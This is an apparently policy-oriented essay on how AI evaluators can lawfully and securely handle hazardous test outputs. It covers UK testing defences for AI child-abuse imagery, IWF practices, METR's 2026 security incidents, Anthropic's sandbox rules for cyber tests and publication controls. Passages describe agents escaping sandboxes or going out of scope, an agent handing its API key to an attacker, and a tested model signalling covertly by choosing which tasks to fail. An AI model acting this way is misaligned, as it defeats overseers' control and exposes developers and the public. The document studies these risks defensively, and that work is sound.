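Technical precautions don't remove the legal problem. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that AI-generated abuse images are already illegal to make, possess or distribute. The 1978 Act also covers stored data that someone could convert into such an image, so keeping the picture encrypted or never displaying it doesn't help. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that "making" requires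 a deliberate act by someone who knows that the result is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. That protects a user whose innocent request produces such an image, but it offers much less protection to a tester who asks for one on purpose, especially if the model's safeguards are off.

The existing exceptions are narrow. A person charged with simple possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason, and in *Atkins v DPP* (2000) the High Court accepted that genuine research might qualify, but told courts to be sceptical. The main exception for making an image covers acts necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime, but it is far from certain that a court would agree. The Home Office says in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies are "legally blocked,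 or face significant legal risk". The second description seems more accurate, but few companies would want to risk prosecution to find out.

### The British testing defence

The British government proposed a solution in November 2025, and Parliament enacted it in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. These testers may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would cover a generator that police had seized. They may also test whether a technology could create such material, which would cover a commercial model before its release.

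The Act doesn't list who can qualify. The UK Government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise staff in government departments. The section doesn't exclude independent evaluators.

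The Act now covers a long list of harms, but an earlier draft covered only tests of abuse image generators. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson to another peer, explains that the government widened the draft to cover other harms, including advice on grooming.

| Material | What the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| Photographs and realistic images of child abuse | Making, sharing and possessing them |
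| Other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Possessing them |
| Generators built or adapted to make abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing and supplying them |
| Written guidance on abusing children | Possessing it |
| Extreme pornography, including images of strangulation | Possessing it and, for strangulation, publishing it |
| Intimate images of adults, including fakes | Sharing real ones; creating fakes or asking for them |

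The 2026 Act extends the existing offence to advice on making abuse images with AI. A tester's collection of prompts that reliably bypass a model's safeguards might count as such advice, even if the tester has deleted every image.

The list also omits two offences that the same Act creates, for pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with a child under 16. A realistic image from a test could fall under the second offence as well as the 1978 Act. Both new offences have their own legitimate-reason defence, and ministers can add to the list by regulation, so the omission seems worth fixing but not a serious obstacle.

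Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They may also make it an offence to break the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. A tester who breaks a condition could face a much heavier penalty if they also lose the defence, because making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years in prison. The Act leaves it to the regulations to settle whether breaking a condition removes the defence.

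The Act doesn't specify the conditions. The government promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Lord Hanson spoke of "strict mandatory operational safeguards" without listing them. According to the memorandum, the details will be technical and will have to change as AI does. That is a reasonable argument for leaving them out of the Act, but doing so limits parliamentary scrutiny. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but individual authorisations need no parliamentary approval and ministers may set the conditions administratively, so Parliament might never vote on how many images a tester may make or how soon the tester must delete them.

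Testers cannot yet use the defence. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but only as a power to make regulations. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any regulations or authorised any testers. Until the regulations exist, a minister's permission would not give a tester this defence.

A facility would want the testing regulations in place before ministers bring sections 72 to 74 of the Act into force. Those sections, which were not in force in August 2026, create an offence of making, adapting or possessing an abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is meant for offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. But a team that retrained an image model until it stopped refusing might have "adapted" it under the Act, and directors who consented could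 be liable too. The offence has exceptions for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but no general exception for safety testing.

### A defence or a duty?

The main criticism of the defence was that it lets developers test without requiring them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing "cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on developers. In January 2026, MPs asked the government about compulsory testing in written questions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2026), began his reply by pointing out that creating the material is already illegal. The testing sections of the Act do not require developers to test.

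The NSPCC has a point. A developer that suspects its model would fail has a reason not to test it, because once it knows about the weakness, it has to fix the model or explain why it didn't. The harm is also growing quickly. The government's factsheet reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a 26,385 per cent increase, which implies it found only 13 the year before.

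A general duty to test would also lead many more organisations to create and handle these images, including small companies with no experience of doing so. One compromise would be to require every developer to have its model tested but let an authorised specialist do the testing. Developers could also do more checks that don't produce illegal images.

### American law

The United States has no equivalent of section 111. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test models for this purpose, and discusses a safe harbour that would shield them from liability if they followed set conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in the article, argues that the law should encourage major developers to maximise the safety of models used by tens of millions of people.

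Federal law gives people charged with possessing such images a defense if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who gets one image unexpectedly, but the defense doesn't cover producing images, and a planned series of tests could easily exceed the limit.

Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator, to make realistic abuse images, and charged him with producing, distributing and possessing them and with sending them to a minor. A district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The appeal court issued its opinion on 25 August in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) summarises the opinion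 as holding that the Constitution protects private possession of such images at home if they depict no real person and never leave the house.

The court worked from two Supreme Court precedents. A 1969 decision protects possession of obscene material at home, and a 2002 decision rejected the government's arguments for banning purely virtual abuse images. A 1990 decision allows states to ban home possession of abuse images of real children. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, argues that the Supreme Court now needs to clarify the law.

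Testers can't rely on the ruling, because an evaluation facility isn't a home and the ruling left the charge of producing the images in place. Testers also can't be sure that an output resembles no real child, because image models learn from photographs of real people. The factsheet mentions a web page that linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Two bills in Congress address other parts of the problem. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a summary of one Senate bill, describes a voluntary framework for removing abuse images from training data, with limited protection from liability. In a statement supporting the bill, Senator Cornyn says that many companies do not screen their data because of its size. The other bill, which was being amended in May 2026 according to the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), would limit the liability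 of companies that store abuse material for the police. Congress is evidently willing to consider protecting people who handle existing images for a good reason, but neither bill seems aimed at testers, who may create new ones.

### Testing the parts separately

Testers without a legal defence are limited to legal material. They can, for example, check separately whether a model produces ordinary pictures of clothed children and whether it produces sexual images of adults. Image generators routinely combine subjects that never appeared together in their training data, so a model that can do both can probably combine them.

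This test measures the model's underlying ability but provides little evidence about its safeguards. A developer might have trained the model to refuse the combination while allowing each part, and only a request for the combination would show whether that training works. Most general-purpose image models that allow adult content would also fail, so the test does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

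Passing the component test isn't conclusive either. If the developer removed sexual images from the training data, the model may be unable to draw them, but someone who downloads it can train it further on their own images. For a downloadable model, the tester should repeat the test after modest retraining on legal adult images. Even then, the tester has to guess how much effort an offender would make.

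The result is most useful for deciding what the developer should remove. A model that lacks either component is harder to misuse, and keeping the two kinds of image apart is often easier than finding every abusive one. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn have published a protocol on preventing such misuse, which AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes as practical steps for developers, hosting services and others.

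### Matching fingerprints in training data

Testers can also check the model's training data for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from each image. The usual kind of fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so the software can recognise a copy without a person having to look at it. British border officers will use the same principle to check phones against a police database of millions of files. The scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without showing the image.

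The best-known example is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a 2023 study by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. It examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Thiel had to search the dataset without downloading illegal images, so he used its safety scores to select the links most likely to lead to sexual material and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft fingerprinting service. He then looked for entries that were mathematically similar to the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such images, helped verify the results.

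Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. That is fewer than one suspected image per million entries, which shows why he couldn't just run an image classifier over the whole dataset. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 would have produced more than five million false alarms. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that child protection organisations had helped it identify.

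Thiel regarded his figure as an undercount because some links had stopped working since developers downloaded the images, the safety scores were imperfect, and a fingerprint list contains only images that someone has already found and classified. The last problem is the hardest to fix. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that from early 2027, if Parliament approves, Ofcom will require large platforms to detect abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted. The requirement will cover only publicly shared content and will depend on classifiers that make mistakes.

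A clean dataset doesn't show that the model is safe, since a model can combine legal images into an illegal one. Fingerprinting is also not much use for checking a model's outputs, because they are nearly always new and it detects only images that match a known one almost exactly. Fingerprinting is still worth doing because it removes real victims' images from circulation and can show that a facility's copy of a dataset may be illegal to hold.

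### Stopping before the image exists

In a text-only test, staff disconnect the image generator and send prompts to the filter that screens users' requests. If the filter lets through 20 of 5,000 prompts that it should block, the full system would have failed on at most 0.4 per cent of the 5,000, and probably on fewer, because the model itself might have refused some of those 20.

The result of a text-only test applies only to the prompts that staff thought of. Offenders share methods and may have found innocent-looking wording that gets past the filter. The test also misses requests that depend on a picture, such as a request to alter an uploaded photograph. A chatbot's text output could itself be illegal if it amounts to guidance on abusing a child.

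Many systems have a second filter that checks each image before the user sees it. Developers can measure how often it blocks harmless pictures, but they need real abuse images to measure how many of those it catches. They could send the filter to an organisation that lawfully holds such images and get back only the scores, much as OpenSAFELY sends researchers' code to patients' records. However, the collection may be mostly photographs, and a filter that recognises those might miss AI-generated images with different visual flaws.

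An output filter also doesn't protect a tester, because the system has already made the image by the time the filter blocks it. These indirect checks can reveal many weak models, but they can't confirm that a complete system refuses when a determined person asks for an illegal image. Only a test that risks producing one can do that, so the legal defence remains necessary.

### The Internet Watch Foundation

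The IWF shows how a private organisation can handle this material lawfully. The BBC describes it as one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to actively search for abuse images. Its analysts rely on the crime-prevention exception and on an agreement between prosecutors and police about how to apply it. The agreement doesn't give anyone immunity. Relevant factors under it include how quickly a person reported an image, how securely they stored it and whether they copied it more than they needed to.

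Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) work in a room that other staff can't freely enter. They assess each image, grade its severity and, where appropriate, create a digital fingerprint that technology companies can use to block copies. Most of the IWF's value to those companies comes from web addresses and fingerprints, which it can share without sharing the images.

This approach would suit an evaluation facility in several respects. The facility needs to learn whether the system failed and how badly, so a reviewer could record a verdict and a severity grade, then delete the image immediately. Staff would have to turn off automatic saving of transcripts and backups beforehand, or copies would survive. They could keep a digital fingerprint of the image to search for stray copies. They should not keep the prompt together with the random number that started the generation, because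 anyone with both and the same model could often recreate the image.

Stopping a test at the first illegal image would limit how many staff make. A tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a safeguarded system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Staff testing a system that reliable may never see an illegal image. If the safeguards are poor, one image is enough to send the system back to its developer. Stopping early prevents testers from measuring the failure rate precisely, but the developer has to fix the system either way.

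The IWF (2025) has welcomed the idea of testing models, but testing raises a problem that its ordinary work doesn't. Its analysts normally look for images that offenders have already made. If they tested a commercial model over the internet, any illegal image it produced would first exist on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. An authorisation that named only the IWF might leave those companies legally exposed. Running the model on the tester's own isolated machines would avoid this, but the developer would have to trust the tester with the weights.

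### Protecting the people who look

The IWF also treats viewing the images as an occupational hazard. Its annual reports describe special training for new analysts, timetabled breaks, a ban on overtime, compulsory monthly counselling and a yearly psychological assessment. These measures seem sensible, but the IWF's own description of them doesn't show how well they work.

Reviewing illegal imagery can probably harm evaluators' mental health. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed people who review harmful material for online platforms. More than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content more often tended to report more distress. The survey can't prove that the content caused the distress, and it would have missed people who had already left the job because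 of the strain. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Evaluators would normally see far fewer images than these moderators, but nobody has established a safe number.

Simple changes to how images are displayed may reduce their emotional effect on reviewers. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tried such changes with reviewers doing their normal jobs at Google. Showing images in grey instead of colour significantly reduced the emotional effect, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease let online workers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, and found that this could reduce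 exposure without making the work slower or less accurate.

Neither experiment involved child abuse images, and a reviewer of those may have to judge someone's age from details that blurring hides. A facility could start with a small, grey, blurred image and let the reviewer reveal only what the decision requires. Many test images will be easy to classify even when blurred. The facility could ask for a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure, to avoid exposing another person needlessly.

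## Who may see hazardous outputs and where they are kept

A reviewer who confirms that an image is illegal can record a verdict and delete the image immediately. Transcripts of hacking and biology tests are harder to delete, because staff need them to check scores, look for misbehaviour and answer later questions about a run. They may also contain a working exploit or protocol, so the facility has to control who opens each transcript for as long as it exists, and then find every copy when it is time to delete it.

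### Where a transcript goes

Several copies of a transcript may exist by the end of a run. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), an outside audit of the platform METR uses for its tests, describes a typical setup. The platform stores run logs in Amazon's cloud and details of each run in a database, makes automated backups, and lets staff read transcripts through a web viewer. Deleting a transcript from the viewer would leave the other copies in place.

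The developer may hold another copy of the outputs if the test ran through its service. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's move toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. A hacking campaign or a weapons project can look harmless one request at a time, so Anthropic needs to compare requests over a longer period. That is a good reason to keep customers' conversations, but an evaluator then can't delete the whole record of a test without the developer's help.

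### Who can open it

METR lets only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation generate or read its outputs, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). Its platform checks this each time someone tries to open a transcript. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions about their work. METR also warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on the display outside a meeting room.

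METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Information | Keys to models |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished transcripts and results from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without the usual safeguards |
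| Highly sensitive information | Developers' secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents | None |

METR puts information barriers around the last two categories and tries to keep the first two convenient for researchers. This suits an organisation whose main duty is to protect developers' secrets. But the categories depend mostly on how secret the model is, and a public model can also write a working exploit. The transcript containing that exploit would seem to belong in the second category, where access is easier. A facility for hazardous tests would also need to label each transcript by how dangerous its contents are, and apply the stricter of the two labels. Until a specialist has read a transcript, staff could treat it as if it contained the most dangerous output the test might have produced.

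A facility also needs to remove access promptly. The audit describes quarterly reviews of who can open what, and a three-day limit for closing a departing employee's accounts. Three days is long enough to copy an entire archive, so a facility that stores hazardous outputs should close the accounts before the employee leaves the building.

### What went wrong at METR

Attackers targeted METR twice in the first half of 2026. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. Anyone on the internet could find the server, but using it required a Google login. The researcher had built the server's software by prompting an AI model, and a flaw in that software silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the public for several days.

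An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that lets a program use a model and charge the use to an account, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. The developer had given METR these credits for free.

METR explains that its tests use models so heavily, and produce so many spurious errors, that staff didn't find the signs unusual. Its dashboard didn't show every user when requests were hitting the account's limits. The key had no spending limit, and because METR wasn't paying, there was no bill to alert anyone. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines, and introduced a security review for any application a researcher wants to put online.

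In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. METR turned off internal access to sensitive data and nearly all its public services while it investigated.

During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The queries normally returned only published data, but a bug could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data too. The database also held some data from sensitive models by mistake. METR took the service down when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had briefly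 probed the service, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data.

METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems. It has also hired a security lead, expanded its logging of database queries and made its credentials expire sooner. The separate environment seems the most important change, because a bug in the transcript viewer can't reveal anything else if the viewer has its own database containing only published transcripts.

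The key theft also shows the risk of relying on audits. The auditor had approved the design of METR's controls as of August 2025, but the audit excluded developers' sandboxes and did not test whether the controls worked over time. The attacker got the key from a personal server. An audit of a facility that holds hazardous outputs should cover every machine that stores a key or a transcript, including those researchers set up themselves.

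### Keeping evidence without keeping the hazard

Victims that had missed the break-ins might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not searched its old transcripts in July 2026. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the April runs would have been gone by then. A six-month limit would have preserved the April runs but not the January run, which Anthropic found in August.

Old transcripts also let evaluators check whether a test measured what they thought it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts for problems that a score alone doesn't show, such as refusals and faulty tool use.

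An archive of hazardous outputs becomes more useful to a thief with every run that staff add. METR has used short retention periods to protect its partners' sensitive data. No single retention period would suit every hazard, because the need for evidence and the danger of keeping it change at different rates.

In a hacking test, the transcript lines that show an agent attacked an outsider may also be the exploit, so staff can't always delete the exploit and keep the evidence. But exploits usually become less dangerous as owners patch their systems, so it is reasonable to keep these transcripts for years under strict control. A written pathogen protocol stays dangerous, while its value as evidence falls quickly once experts have graded it. The facility could keep the grades and delete the protocol after the developer has had a chance to dispute the result. If an agent with tools wrote the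 protocol, staff would need to check what else it did during the run before deleting it.

For long-term storage, a facility could encrypt the transcripts, disconnect the archive from other networks and require two people to unlock it. The facility could have a model search the archive, as Anthropic did with Claude, and show investigators only the suspicious passages. That model would have access to every hazard in the archive, so it would need its own sandbox.

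Some records are safe enough to keep much longer. A list of which outside addresses a sandbox contacted, and when, could have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment without preserving the attacks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes logs that nobody can alter, so that investigators can check months or years later who had access and which computations they ran. Transcripts shouldn't go into such a log, because nobody could delete them afterwards.

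The log could instead hold a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the transcript. Editing the transcript would change the code, so an investigator could recalculate it years later to check that nobody has edited the transcript since the facility calculated the hash. The check wouldn't detect earlier edits, so the facility would have to create both the transcript and the hash where the agent can't alter them.

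### Proving that a file is gone

METR's auditor lists a certificate of destruction for each storage device METR destroys. But Amazon owns the hardware behind METR's platform and is responsible for destroying it. A certificate for one disk is also weak evidence that a particular transcript in cloud storage is gone, because copies may be on several disks.

A more practical method is to encrypt each transcript with its own key and later destroy the key. Every encrypted copy, including forgotten backups, then becomes unreadable. A second organisation could hold part of the key and confirm that it had destroyed its part. The method works only if nobody has copied the whole key or saved the decrypted text.

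Whether a facility can prove it deleted a file depends on how it handled the file while it existed. If its logs record that three people opened a protocol, all in a workspace that blocks copying, the remaining risk is what those three remember or photographed. But if someone emailed the protocol to a partner, the facility must rely on the partner's word that it was deleted, as UK Biobank did with the institutions that downloaded its data.

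*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question how developers can run sensitive tests without leaking classified data. Its suggestions include guaranteeing deletion and running tests on government hardware in secure facilities. Testing inside the facility seems safer because it leaves fewer outside copies to delete. METR's investigators worked similarly at OpenAI.

### The access–risk matrix

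The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to compare the security risks of different kinds of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It defines seven categories of risk, and treats weaponisation as a possible outcome of the others. Its matrix rates these risks for eight kinds of access, from sending a model prompts to changing its weights.

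A high rating means the access is a primary way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps substantially, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Stored transcripts fall under the row for evaluation data and results, which is shown here with a column of definitions.

| Risk | What happens | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
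| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model | Not applicable | None given |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Medium | Results reveal the model's abilities and the direction of development |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data | Low | Same as above |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
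| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | High | Findings and methods could get out |
| Credential compromise | Someone uses stolen logins or keys | Medium | Attackers could obtain credentials for the evaluation systems |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | Not applicable | None given |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Low | Threat models could help an attacker choose targets |

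METR's transcript viewer supports the high rating for accidental exposure. The low rating for weaponisation makes sense for scores and reports about a model, but a working exploit would deserve a high rating under the matrix's definitions, because a thief could use it directly. Access persistence also matters for an archive, since a former evaluator with a working login could keep reading new transcripts.

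Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expect others to revise them. Google supported the project, and AI developers took part in the workshops. The matrix focuses on what a developer could lose. Its subject, outside access to developers' closed models, would explain that focus without any influence from Google.

The recommendations that accompany the matrix deal more directly with transcripts. Hurel and colleagues say evaluators should have policies for storing, moving and retaining them, and contracts should require that data be destroyed. They list both measures under model theft, because someone with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation of it. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant accounts. They don't propose a retention period, so each developer and evaluator would have to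 negotiate one.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when the tester runs cyber evaluations with its own sandboxes, agents or surrounding software. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model. The tester should keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox and verify the setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

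Before the test, the tester should ask the model to look for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. If the model escapes, it must stop and report it. People should supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution.

Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the test.

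These practices respond closely to the summer's incidents and would probably have prevented the ones in Irregular's environment. But the published list covers only how to run cyber tests. It doesn't cover who may read the transcripts afterwards, where testers should store them or when to delete them. Anthropic may deal with these matters in private contracts, but a public standard would let outsiders judge the terms. Such a standard could require testers to tell the developer where every copy of the transcripts is, report a suspected leak within a fixed number of hours and record each deletion.

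### Who should run the facility

If the developer runs the facility, the model's weights don't have to leave the developer. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations for this reason, although they think governments would resist foreign inspectors without an international agreement. Developers can also spend far more on security than most evaluators can. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

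The drawback is that the developer would control the evidence of its own failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists ways a company could weaken a dangerous-capability test, such as making little effort to draw out the model's abilities, giving outsiders a weaker version or leaving out important results. A company that runs the archive could also set a short retention period and call it a safety measure. Confidentiality agreements might discourage a visiting evaluator from objecting, which is why Tlaie and Farrell insist that legal protections for secrets should not weaken whistleblower protections.

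A government can clear staff to see classified material and authorise tests that would otherwise be illegal. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021), which discusses AI products for defending computer systems, argues that a government can be an "honest broker" that tests companies' products impartially and protects their intellectual property. This argument is less convincing for tests of attacking ability, because governments also conduct cyberattacks. An intelligence agency might want to use a new exploit from the archive instead of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. A government facility would need a rule requiring such flaws to be reported to the maker by default, and someone outside the intelligence agencies to enforce it.

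An independent evaluator doesn't sell models or supply hacking operations, but it depends on developers for access. A breach at one evaluator can also expose several developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one study. METR had only about 30 staff in 2025, and an attacker might find it easier to break into a small non-profit than into any of the four companies.

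A shared centre could give several evaluators secure rooms, isolated computers and storage that none of them could afford alone. It would also concentrate the risk, which may be an advantage for some hazards. Suppose four evaluators each keep an archive with a 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. A single shared archive would be the worse choice on this measure only if its chance of a serious leak were higher than that, nearly four times the chance for each separate archive.

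A leak from a shared archive would expose everything at once. This is a strong reason to keep developers' secrets in separate archives, because each additional theft does more damage. For pathogen protocols, one leaked copy may do most of the harm, so it matters more to have fewer places that can leak. A shared archive would probably also attract better attackers, which would make a leak more likely.

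A shared centre for the most dangerous written material seems worth the risk of keeping it all in one place, as long as the centre's operator can't read what it stores. Each evaluator could hold the keys to its own transcripts, and developers could keep their weights on their own premises. A centre that relied on fees from a few developers might hesitate to report their failures, so its funding would need care. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities to accredit evaluators. The same authorities could inspect the centre, so the government would have oversight without holding a copy of the archive.

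## Deciding what an evaluation may publish

A facility can secure every transcript and still do harm through its report. Its readers need different amounts of detail. A customer choosing a model may need only a score, while a software maker can't easily fix a flaw without seeing how the attack works. Trusted research environments (TREs) usually release nothing until a checker has approved it. An evaluation facility could do the same, with stricter checks for more detailed outputs.

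| Output | Who may receive it | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Anyone | Software confirms that it is one number from the scoring program; a person compares it with earlier reports |
| Result for each task | The developer and vetted evaluators; the public only if no result points to an unpatched product | Someone who knows the tasks considers what each result reveals |
| Written summary | Anyone | A specialist in the hazard reads every sentence |
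| Redacted transcript | Outside reviewers; the public in rare cases | A specialist compares it with the original, and a second person tries to work out what is missing |
| Full transcript | Named reviewers, inside the facility | Staff log each reading and let no copy leave |
| Artefact | Nobody, except that a software maker may receive an exploit for its own product | Two people authorise the transfer |

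These tiers are only starting points, because a long transcript of a harmless proxy test may be safe for anyone to read, while a single sentence revealing a new way into a hospital's computers is not.

### Which statistical rules still work

Green and colleagues point out that software can check a regression coefficient, because a statistic whose mathematical form makes it safe only has to meet simple conditions. The nearest equivalent in an evaluation is an overall score, but a paragraph of text can't be judged safe by its form.

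The caution about cells of 0 or 100 per cent also applies here. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were taking when they broke out, asks agents to turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of tasks each model solved in three groups: ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the 193 kernel tasks, so that zero reveals 193 individual results. Those failures are little use to an attacker, but an attacker who saw a score of 193 out of 193 would learn that a model could exploit every one of those flaws.

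Minimum counts don't work for deciding which evaluation results to publish, because they are designed to keep individuals from being identified. A result showing that a model wrote a working exploit in 400 of 500 runs is more useful to an attacker than one showing a single success, but it would meet a minimum count more easily.

Green and colleagues note that in statistical research, a result based on many people is usually both better evidence and safer for each person. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, better evidence tends to be less safe to publish, since the most convincing proof that a model can write an exploit, for example, is the exploit itself.

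### How much a result can carry

One way to compare outputs is to count the bits they can carry. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Published result | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes in 100 runs | 101 | 6.66 bits |
| Total solved out of ExploitGym's 898 tasks | 899 | 9.81 bits |
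| Totals for its three groups (520, 185 and 193 tasks) | 521 × 186 × 194, or about 18.8 million | 24.2 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of the 898 tasks | 2⁸⁹⁸ | 898 bits |
| Transcript of 50,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 400,000 bits |

Ordinary prose carries far less than 8 bits per character because readers can predict much of it, but an agent smuggling information out could write less predictable text that carries more.

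The limits matter most if the agent under test tries to send a message through its results, which it could do by choosing which tasks to fail. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks. A model that could solve exactly those tasks could send at most 157 bits through a published list of passes and fails. That is enough for a 128-bit encryption key, if someone outside knew how to read the list. If the facility published only the total, the model could send just over 7 bits.

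Capping the number of bits an evaluation publishes limits how much information can leak, but the number of bits doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a model can exploit a named product, and an attacker who learns that it can will know to focus on that product. A 50,000-character transcript about tidying a spreadsheet is harmless, even though it contains far more bits.

### Information hazards

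A short true statement can create an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He divides these hazards partly by how the information spreads.

Artefacts and full transcripts mostly pose what Bostrom calls a data hazard, in which specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A summary without those details can still pose an idea hazard if a capable reader can work out the rest from the general approach. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it. An alarming score can do that without describing any method. In the H5N1 dispute, the American advisory board at first wanted the idea published and the data withheld, which helps only if readers can't easily derive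 the data from the idea.

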